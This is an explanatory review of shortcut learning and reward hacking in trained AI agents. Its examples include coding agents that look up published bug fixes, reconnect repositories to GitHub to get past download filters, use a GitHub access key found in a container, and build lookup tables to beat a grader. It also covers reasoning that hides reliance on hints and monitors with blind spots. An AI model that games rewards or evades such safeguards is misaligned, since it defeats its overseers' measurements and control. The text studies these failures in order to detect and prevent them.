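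Wall sliding exploits the simulator's physics without telling the agent where the goal is. Hiding the opponent revealed the shortcut in Pong, but hiding parts of the agent's input would not reveal wall sliding. Changing what happens in a collision would reveal it. More accurate physics fixes this kind of fault directly, whereas a perfect simulation of Pong's ball and paddles would leave the opponent's behaviour just as informative.

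When designers cannot make a simulator accurate enough, they often use domain randomisation. They train the agent in many versions of the simulator with different textures, lighting, friction or weights, hoping that the real world will be similar enough to one of them. CoinRun shows the limitation of this approach, since its 100,000 levels were heavily randomised but the coin's position was not. Likewise, varying the colour of the walls would not have stopped agents from sliding along them.

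Too much randomness can also change the task. Suau and colleagues give the example of an agent walking beside a cliff. If its steps sometimes go in a random direction, the best route stays away from the edge, so an agent trained that way will take an unnecessary detour when its steps are reliable.

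## Language-model experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

In most of the cases so far, researchers noticed a shortcut after training and then had to work out what it was. An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows what it is from the start, can set its reliability, and can count how often a model uses it.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a language model learns to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. Each solution comes with someone's opinion of it, which is "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". The opinion "incorrect" accompanies a share p of the wrong solutions and 1 − p of the right ones. At p = 0.5 this opinion is uninformative, and at p = 1 it reveals whether the solution is correct.

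*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trains text classifiers on data in which a planted cue has two strengths, then tests them on data in which the cue indicates the wrong label. Before adding the cue, the experimenters mislabel 20% of the examples, which can make the cue a better predictor of the label than the meaning of the text. Few natural cues have this advantage, so results from planted cues may exaggerate what happens in ordinary training.

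Planting one cue can also create another by accident. *Zuse* (2026) reports training a language model to answer multiple-choice questions while ignoring planted notes, each of which named a wrong option. The share of notes the model followed fell from 37.6% to 0.2%, but its accuracy was 81.7% with the notes and only 75.6% without them, because the model could use each note to rule out an option. In a later run where some notes named the right option, accuracy was 71.9% with notes and 75.5% without them, and the model followed 16.8% of the notes.

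### Choosing a tool from a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python helps. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model makes several attempts at each question (eight here) and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of which tools it used.

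In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind. For the factual questions, the cue was a line naming an invented web index as the source, the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They then gave the trained agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched the web on DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

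| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web index | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Adding the cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points in agents trained on the same questions without it. The association between the cue and searching therefore came from training with the cue, which appeared only on questions that searching helps to answer.

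A test that scores only final answers could easily miss this behavior. With the web-index cue, the agent searched on two fifths of the GSM8K problems, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the cue. It could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. The answer-tag cue lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The researchers marked the mathematics problems with cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a code notebook or the first line of a Python script. They expected a similar effect, but these cues hardly increased the use of Python on factual questions. One possible reason is that the agent had not learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Another possible reason is that the programming cues were less suggestive.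 Yang and colleagues separated these explanations by swapping the cues. The table gives the change in needless tool use, in percentage points, for all the cues and tests.

| Cue suggests | Added to factual questions (learned) | Added to mathematics (not learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Programming | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The 5.2 figure comes from the Python-script cue, which had nearly the same effect on an agent trained without the cue. So a substantial shortcut formed only when the agent had learned the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool.

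Yang and colleagues conclude that agents may become more susceptible to such shortcuts as they become more capable. One task that the agent learned and one that it didn't are weak evidence for this. The reward could explain the difference between the tasks more simply. GRPO reinforces searching when attempts that include a search score better than the rest. If running Python rarely changed whether the agent solved a problem, GRPO would have done little to reinforce Python calls, with or without a cue.

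The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue indicated a factual question. When all the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue raised needless searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% of them were factual, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. On GSM8K it was 8.4 points at 80% and zero at 70%. This looks like a threshold between 70% and 80%, though each figure comes from a single training run with a single cue. At 50%, where the cue carried no information, the increase on DeepMath was still 2.1 points, which gives an idea of the noise.

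The threshold is unlikely to be the same elsewhere. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failures, whereas here a cue that was wrong 10% of the time still had a large effect. This may be because a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the reward, while an agent that searches needlessly here loses nothing if its answer is right.

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by adding such a cost. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model would need each tool call to answer the question, and every unnecessary call lowered the reward by 0.5:

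total reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

With this reward, none of the three search cues raised needless searches by more than 0.3 points, and overall accuracy on mathematics did not fall. Designers only need to recognise an unnecessary action to use this remedy, whereas most of the remedies in earlier sections require them to know the cue. But the published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where the agents almost stopped searching. They do not show whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

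### Optional shortcuts in BaitBench

Models may also take shortcuts after training, when they work as agents. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write programs that predict a target value from a table of data. An agent could edit its program, score it on a public test set and try again until its time ran out. *BAITBENCH* then scored the final program on hidden data without the shortcut.

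In the first of three tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and has 50 features x. Its target is

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where β is the same for every row and b is an offset specific to the entity, unrelated to the features. The features account for 40% of the variation in y, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. A program that learns only β leaves 60% unexplained, so its typical error is √0.6 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations. But every entity in the public test also has four rows in the training data, with nearly identical features. Averaging their targets leaves only the noise in the test row (20%) and in the average (5%), for an error of √0.25 = 0.5. The hidden data contains new entities, for which there is nothing to average.

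The second task has no entity labels, but each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with the same target. In the third task, the labels are assigned at random with equal probability, so no legitimate method can reliably beat 50% accuracy, and a good agent would report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each, half the time with an extra rule against relying on leakage, duplicates, entity overlap and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final program exploited a shortcut. The last column of the table shows how often, among runs that both judges flagged, the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid.

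| Agent | Used shortcut, basic instructions | Used shortcut, with extra rule | Identified or questioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 21% |
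| All | 60.2% | 54.0% | 59% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The rates also differed between tasks, at 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. In the coin-flip task, agents often broke the instructions by reading the test labels, but the judges did not count this unless the final program used them.

It is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong under the basic instructions, which prohibited using the test labels and set the goal of getting the lowest error, but did not mention overlap or duplicates. Averaging a user's past values is a sensible way to predict that user's next one, and a company whose customers return would want a program that did so. As with hospital information in X-ray models, whether the shortcut is appropriate depends on where the program will be used, which the agents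 did not know. A standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would also exploit the near-copies without the agent noticing them, and the judges' definition of reward hacking included this kind of unwitting exploitation. The 60.2% therefore measures how often the programs failed to generalise as the designers intended, and only some of those cases involve misconduct.

The extra rule removes most of this ambiguity. It required agents to treat any gain from such a shortcut as invalid, leave the shortcut out of the final program and report it. The rate fell by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Among agents that used the shortcut under both sets of instructions, the share that explicitly questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the rule. An agent that recognises a method as prohibited and submits it anyway is at fault in a way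 that an agent following the basic instructions may not be.

These rates depend heavily on the environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that gave them opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from stray metadata or tamper with the scoring. It found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Those shortcuts are easier to recognise as cheating than BaitBench's, which resemble ordinary data analysis.

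The results of pilot experiments by Prasad and colleagues varied just as much. The researchers saw no cheating when agents tried to improve the training of a small language model from scratch, even under added pressure. In a second pilot, agents tried to improve an existing model. They cheated in two of three runs without a logging requirement, and in none of the three runs that required them to log their experiments. BaitBench required logging in every run, but most agents still used the shortcuts.

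### Does the written reasoning reveal the shortcut?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. People could find shortcuts by reading this text if it showed which information the model had used. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in the reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the model writes a plausible but fabricated solution.

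The best-known test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the answers that a hint had influenced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers increased acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

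Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models answered each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 20–45% of trials, depending on the model. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

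Acknowledgement averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. It also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and used other models for unclear cases, put average acknowledgement at 82.6% on the same responses. A single percentage for how honestly a model reports its reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

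Models usually reveal less in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, keywords from the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, while in only 0.5% they appeared in the final answer alone. A keyword shows that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted relying on it.

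Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful reasoning. An explanation in words must omit much of a network's computation, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models, which failed to mention influential hints at least 80% of the time. Replacing the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

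They also asked how often a hint would appear in at least one of k attempts. If c of n sampled responses mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 16 attempts and a hint attributed to a professor, one model came close to 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or in a visual pattern of black squares.

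This supports the argument that some omissions are a matter of selection, but it offers little reassurance to someone monitoring a model. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it. A monitor normally sees only one attempt, and would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Hint tests on finished models also differ from training in which a shortcut earns reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used three environments with planted exploits to compare reinforcement learning, which improves a model's score by changing its weights, with an automatic search for written instructions that improve the score. Instructions that often led to hacking tended to describe the exploit in detail. Models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit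 less consistently, and generally only in passing.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted shortcuts show what training can teach a model, but estimating how often this happens in practice requires less artificial faults. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly artificial environment in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by tampering with the test rather than by using leaked information. Passing the test earns reward, but the researchers can calculate separately whether the arithmetic is right, so they know exactly how often the model cheats.

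Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini. In about 1.2% of these examples, o4-mini had cheated without being prompted to, and the usual filter had kept them because it kept everything that passed the test. Reinforcement learning then led several of the models to cheat, one of them in 96% of its answers, but Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. The same exploitable test can therefore be nearly harmless or ruin the training, depending on the model and its earlier training data.

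Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied test faults that nobody had planted. MBPP is a widely used collection of short Python problems, each with about three tests. Some wrong programs pass all the tests for a problem. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, basing the reward on either the original tests or only the added ones. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and kept everything else the same. Zhang had registered the main comparison in advance, with 1.5 percentage points as the size of difference that would count as important.

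The two models performed almost equally well on 292 problems outside the training set, all scored with the additional tests. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). But the model trained with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward in training.

"Leaky" here means that the tests let wrong programs pass; the model receives no information about the right answer. These tests do little to make training favour wrong programs. If a right and a wrong program for the same problem both pass, GRPO gives them the same reward, so training doesn't favour either over the other. When all the passing programs in a group are wrong, training favours only wrong programs. By the stricter tests, this happened in about 12% of the groups in which any program passed.

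Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weakness. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Models that had not yet trained on these problems already made most of the same mistakes. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in this share, although one comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise.

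The result is still a reason to distrust training scores, because the extra 8.37 points of reward came with no measurable gain in ability. It also suggests a check that takes little computation. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and flagged the problems where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged problems failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A manual audit found that about half of all these failures were real bugs, and many of the rest came from faults in the additional tests or from disputed conventions.

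Planted errors can have much worse effects. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker that systematically accepted certain wrong answers caused anything from stalled progress to collapse. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also reports that models trained on reasoning tasks exploited unstated assumptions in the checker. The MBPP result doesn't contradict these findings because it covers only small models, short problems and brief training.

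The kind of fault probably matters too. On the problem that most persistently rewarded wrong code, Zhang's audit confirmed 55 wrong programs, all different, so training had no single trick to reinforce. A mistake that passes the tests for one problem is also unlikely to help with the next. Looking up a leaked answer, by contrast, is a single behaviour that earns reward on every task with the same leak.

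## Coding agents that learned to look up the published fix

Companies often train coding agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software. The fix is on the internet, and sometimes also in the files the agent works with. An agent that finds the fix can pass the tests without working out what was wrong.

### How a coding environment works

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, where a version-control program, usually Git, records each version they save as a "commit". Many public repositories are on the website GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose changes as "pull requests". A pull request that fixes a bug often contains the corrected code and new tests that the old code fails.

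That is nearly everything a training environment needs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes a typical pipeline. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests, sets the repository back to the version before the fix, and packs it into a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs to run. The agent receives the issue text and the old code, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. When it finishes, a script runs the hidden tests on its code. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

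The pipeline checks that every task's tests fail on the old code and pass on the code with the published fix. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, uses a similar check. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside started with about 236,000 commits from public repositories and kept 30,000–60,000 of them as tasks.

The bugs come from real projects, but unlike most bugs that programmers give to an agent, they already have a fix. The task designers need that fix to check the tests.

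### Why the fix is still there

Setting a repository back to an earlier commit changes the files in the working folder but deletes nothing from the history. Git keeps the later commits so that programmers can switch between versions without losing work. Branches (separate lines of development) and tags (labels for particular versions, such as releases) still lead to these commits. If a designer copies a repository in 2026 and sets it back to 2023, the copy still contains three years of later changes, including the fix.

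In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin, who work on evaluation at Poolside, describe this fault in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding agents. They also found it in Multi-SWE-bench, and in a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual, whose designers had removed the other branches but left tags that might lead to the fix.

The fixes for artificial bugs can leak too. SWE-smith creates tasks by adding bugs to working code. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that SWE-smith left these bugs as uncommitted changes, so the last commit contained the correct code.

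Validating the tests can also leak the fix. To confirm that the tests pass with the fix in place, the pipeline has to build the fixed project, which may leave compiled files, caches or logs in the container. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the technology company Xiaomi on its language models, lists all of these among the things its researchers had to remove.

The issue text can also give away the solution, because designers often ask a language model to write it from the fix when a pull request has no usable issue. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, treated long lists of requirements as a warning sign because they often copied the reference solution.

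### What one group of attempts teaches

Training doesn't need to single out lookups in order to reinforce them. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research with a relative of GRPO, the method from the tool-choice experiments, again using eight attempts per task. Each attempt's reward R becomes an "advantage",

A = (R − m) / σ,

where m is the average reward of the eight attempts and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

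Suppose the agent looks up the fix and passes in two of the eight attempts. It works honestly in the other six and passes once. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. The normalized reward is therefore (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 for a pass and −0.375/0.484 = −0.77 for a failure. The two lookups average +1.29, while the six honest attempts average (1.29 − 5 × 0.77)/6 = −0.43. Training therefore makes looking up the fix more likely and honest work less likely, even though the honest success gets as much credit as a lookup.

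The size of this effect depends on how hard the task is. The table keeps the two successful lookups fixed and varies how many of the six honest attempts pass.

| Honest passes | Average for lookups | Average for honest work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 1 of 6 | +1.29 | −0.43 | 1.72 |
| 3 of 6 | +0.77 | −0.26 | 1.03 |
| 5 of 6 | +0.38 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

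Looking up the published fix helps an agent most on tasks it can't yet solve, and designers tend to favour hard tasks. Poolside, for example, drops tasks that the starting model always or never solved and samples the rest in proportion to how often the model failed.

The last row also applies once the agent habitually looks up the fix. If all eight attempts do so and pass, every advantage is zero, and the agent no longer learns anything from the task, including how to fix the bug.

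The example assumes that the agent looks up the fix in some attempts before training has rewarded it for doing so, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already tries. This is plausible because programmers often read a project's history when they investigate a bug. In one attempt that Adams and colleagues reproduce, an agent searched the history for the name of a function, found a later commit that solved the problem, and opened it in full.

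### Lookups during training

Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, the SWE-Bench Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and Adams and colleagues traced the gain to later commits in the benchmark's containers. The jump is good evidence that training had made the model more likely to look for published fixes, but it does not show which training tasks had rewarded the habit.

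The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, in containers that still held the later commits. They counted phrases in the model's attempts that are typical of searching a repository's whole history, and the count rose during training. The count includes searches that found nothing, and it would also rise if the model took more steps per task, so it does not by itself establish that lookups were earning the reward.

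Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, in 147 environments that included several collections of bug-fixing tasks. In one audit of a collection called OpenSWE, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and made up about 87% of the total reward. The agents chose when to look, so the two groups may have faced different tasks, but a gap this large is hard to explain by difficulty alone. In another collection, SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 sessions with full marks involved downloads.

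### New routes after the first one closes

The OpenSWE lookups happened after Zarov and colleagues had removed the later commits from the history. The agents looked on the internet instead, and other teams saw the same behavior.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team removed branches, tags and links to the original repository before training its model. At first this stopped agents from looking up the published fix, but late in training they began reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading its history again. The team then added a filter that blocks any command containing both a repository's address and a term associated with downloading, and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. After inspecting attempts by hand, the team concluded that the filter had effectively eliminated the lookups. With the filter in place, the average attempt grew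 from 50 to 130 turns during training, which suggests that agents were no longer finding finished answers. However, the filter only blocks commands that match this pattern, so it doesn't prevent agents from looking up the fix in other ways.

After Poolside's team cleaned the history, its agents looked for the fix on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, some tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, the public stores from which programmers install software. Not all of these attempts succeeded. A registry can hold the answer because a later release of a project includes the fix. Xiaomi's researchers saw the same behaviour in an agent that had to repair pytest, a testing program. It installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

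Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but many tasks need access. The container may have to download other software during set-up, and programmers normally read the documentation or source code of other packages. Zarov and colleagues therefore put the controls outside the container, where the agents could not alter them. A separate program checks every request by address and type, and the environment tightens the rules after set-up, just before the agent's first command. The rules have to fit the task as well as the website, because the public registry for the Go programming language, for instance, can supply later versions of the project that an agent is supposed to repair.

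Agents also got around safeguards unrelated to the internet. In one of Zarov and colleagues' tasks, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The container held the test programs and an existing compiler, which the agents needed for some steps. To catch memorised answers, the environment tested each submission on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. One agent ran the existing compiler on the visible programs, stored the results in a table, and looked them up by a fingerprint that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest one. When the researchers also altered the structure of the programs, the table failed on 98.6% of them. As with randomised simulators, variation helped only for the features that the designers chose to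 vary.

Even a container that blocks every other route to the published fix can't stop a model from remembering it. The model may have read the fix during its original training on text and code from the internet. Zarov and colleagues suspect that a model similarly remembered some results in a betting environment based on past cricket matches. Its bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% that well-calibrated odds would predict.

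### Counting the leaks

Over the whole training run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. These include fixes for crashes, broken tasks and faulty graders as well as leaks.

In 60 environments, the model received some form of the reference answer, usually through feedback. For instance, SWE-rebench V2 listed every hidden test by name with its result after a failed submission. Test names can hint at what the code should do, but they are much less useful than the fix itself. Agents could recover complete solutions in at most 14 environments, a count that also includes environments whose graders relied on files the agents could change.

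A single environment can contain thousands of tasks, so the share of environments with a leak may differ greatly from the share of tasks. In a collection that Xiaomi published, 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%) still had the finished code on the repository's main branch. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro fixed or removed 480 of 731 tasks (66%). This figure does not conflict with the 19%, which counts one particular leak, because it covers defects of every kind, including tests that required something the instructions did not mention. Neither figure measures how often agents used a leak.

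### Detecting lookups

A score that jumps on only one benchmark is a warning sign that is easy to check for, and it was enough to alert Poolside. But several benchmarks had the same fault in their history, and an agent that exploited it in all of them would improve on all of them, just as a better programmer would. This check would also miss a habit that grows slowly, because the score would not jump.

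Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues extracted records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and looked for suspicious patterns within each environment. They searched the commands for signs of lookups and checked whether many sessions had ended with exactly the same score, which often means that a trivial answer earns partial credit. They also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had submitted. They first found many kinds of fault through these checks rather than through reviews of the environments' code.

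Keyword searches scale well but produce many false alarms. Kim and colleagues used deliberately broad rules to search 2,499 of their agent's attempts for suspicious commands and edits. The rules flagged 546 attempts, but closer review confirmed only 31 (5.7%) as reward hacking. Penalising every flagged attempt during training would therefore have punished 515 that were not reward hacking. The confirmed share would probably be higher in containers that still leaked fixes, because more of the agent's searches would find one.

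Language models can do the closer review. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a judge model that reads the full trajectory together with the task, the reference solution and the test results. The judge found eight cases in which an agent had read the expected answer in the task's set-up files, and four in which an agent had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. In one of the four, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found a GitHub access key in the container, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the solution. In all four, the agent then carried out the procedure itself, so its final steps looked like ordinary work and the judge needed the whole trajectory to identify where the information had come from.

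Judges can be wrong or disagree. Kim and colleagues used three language models as judges and took a majority vote. The models agreed on 93% of verdicts, but most attempts were clean, so they would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Adams and colleagues point out that their own judges catch only the kinds of reward hacking that the team already knows about.

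Xiaomi's researchers tried to find unknown leaks before training MiMo-V2.6. They gave a separate "hack agent" examples from earlier runs and had it search each environment for ways to get the answer. It found many routes they had never seen in training. They removed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated this until it could not find a working exploit in any environment. This process can only rule out exploits that the agent can find. The model in training keeps changing and may become better at searching, so the researchers kept auditing its attempts throughout the run.

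### Past history and the future fix

All these methods need a definition of a lookup, and reading a repository's history does not by itself count as one. Suppose that a change in March introduced a bug, the task starts from the code as it stood in May, and the fix arrived in June. An agent that reads the March change to find out what went wrong is doing ordinary debugging, as a programmer working in May could have done. It performs a lookup if it reads the June fix, which did not yet exist in May.

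Kim and colleagues based their judging rules on this distinction. Reading an older commit is legitimate even when its code closely resembles the fix, as can happen when a fix restores what an earlier change broke. The judge counts a commit as a future leak only with evidence that it is later than the task's starting point, concerns the same issue and influenced the submitted code. A search through the history flags an attempt for review but does not count as reward hacking unless the agent found something that should have been hidden.

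Similarly, the rules allow an agent to download a sample project that a user linked in the issue to demonstrate the bug, because the issue is part of the task, but not the pull request that fixed the bug. The rules also separate whether an agent attempted a hack from whether the attempt could have raised its reward. An agent that weakens one of the hidden tests has attempted a hack, but this can't raise its reward because the grader restores the original tests before running them.

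Dates do not always show whether looking something up was cheating. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce a program for drawing three-dimensional scenes. It searched for similar problems and found a small, well-known program of this type on its author's website. The agent's solution was inspired by that program but did not copy it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating. The program was public knowledge, and recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a valuable skill for a programmer.

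The distinction also helps in interpreting the Qwen Team's figures for Qwen-Turbo, another of its models. Agents searched the history in 21.1% of attempts, and 56.6% of those attempts passed, compared with an average of 60.0%. The team had already removed later commits from the training containers, so many of these searches may have been ordinary debugging. Agents retrieved some form of the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed. Both comparisons with the average are across different tasks. If agents look for the solution mainly when they are stuck, the 72.3% pass rate understates how much finding it helps them.

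### Taking away the reward

Reliable judgements can be used in training. In the MiMo-V2.6 run, a grading model compared attempts at the same task, and any attempt it confirmed as a lookup received a reward of zero before the system calculated the advantages. In the eight-attempt example, this leaves the honest success as the only pass, with an advantage of +2.65, while every other attempt gets −0.38. Lookups now average −0.38 and honest attempts +0.13, so training favours honest work. The share of attempts with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout the run. The grader was not solely responsible for this, because the researchers had also cleaned the environments and trained the model on examples of correcting such behaviour.

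The Qwen Team compared Qwen-Turbo trained with and without a monitor. The monitor checks each attempt's commands, downloads and edits against a list of suspicious patterns and penalises the parts that match. After each stage of training, another agent reviews recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The table shows results on three benchmarks. A pass is "flagged" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" otherwise.

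| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Flagged, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Flagged, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 41.4% | 65.0% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 23.8% | 66.3% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% | 20.6% | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 28.6% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

The ordinary test score, which counts both clean and flagged passes, averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the model from the unmonitored run, even though more than two fifths of its passes came from flagged attempts. During that run, the ordinary score could stay high while the clean score fell sharply near the end. In a separate study, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that its own model and a leading competitor both scored much lower when they could no longer access the answers.

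The rise in clean passes from 40.2% to 60.5% overstates how much the monitor improved the model's programming. Without the monitor, the model looked up some fixes that it could have worked out itself, and the clean score counts those as failures. The same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final measurement, so if the model had learned a trick that was not on the monitor's list, passes that used it would have counted as clean.

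## Agents tested after the answer was removed or forbidden

Once developers discover that a coding agent can reach the published fix, they can remove the fix or forbid the agent to use it. Removing it shows how much of the agent's score depended on it. But the agent may keep searching for the fix after it is removed, and it may ignore a prohibition.

CAISI, an AI testing centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test task using information that the designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real setting. Looking up the published fix for a bug is one example, because a new bug has no published fix. Unlike the leakage of test items into training data, solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect a model that is older than the benchmark.

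NIST defines cheating on a test by what the test's designers intended. An unintended solution spoils the measurement even if the agent broke no stated rule and couldn't have known that the designers would object. It can also make comparisons unfair, because a model that respects the spirit of the instructions may score lower than one that doesn't.

In 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past tests for such cases and confirmed the successful ones by hand, which were rare. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents had internet access, OpenAI's o3 used a newer version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks, and four other models never did. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found published solutions three times and o3 once. Failed attempts were much more common. Each Cybench puzzle hides a secret string that proves the puzzle has been solved, and all 14 models in one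 analysis tried at least once to guess it, but no guess succeeded.

### Scores with and without access to the fix

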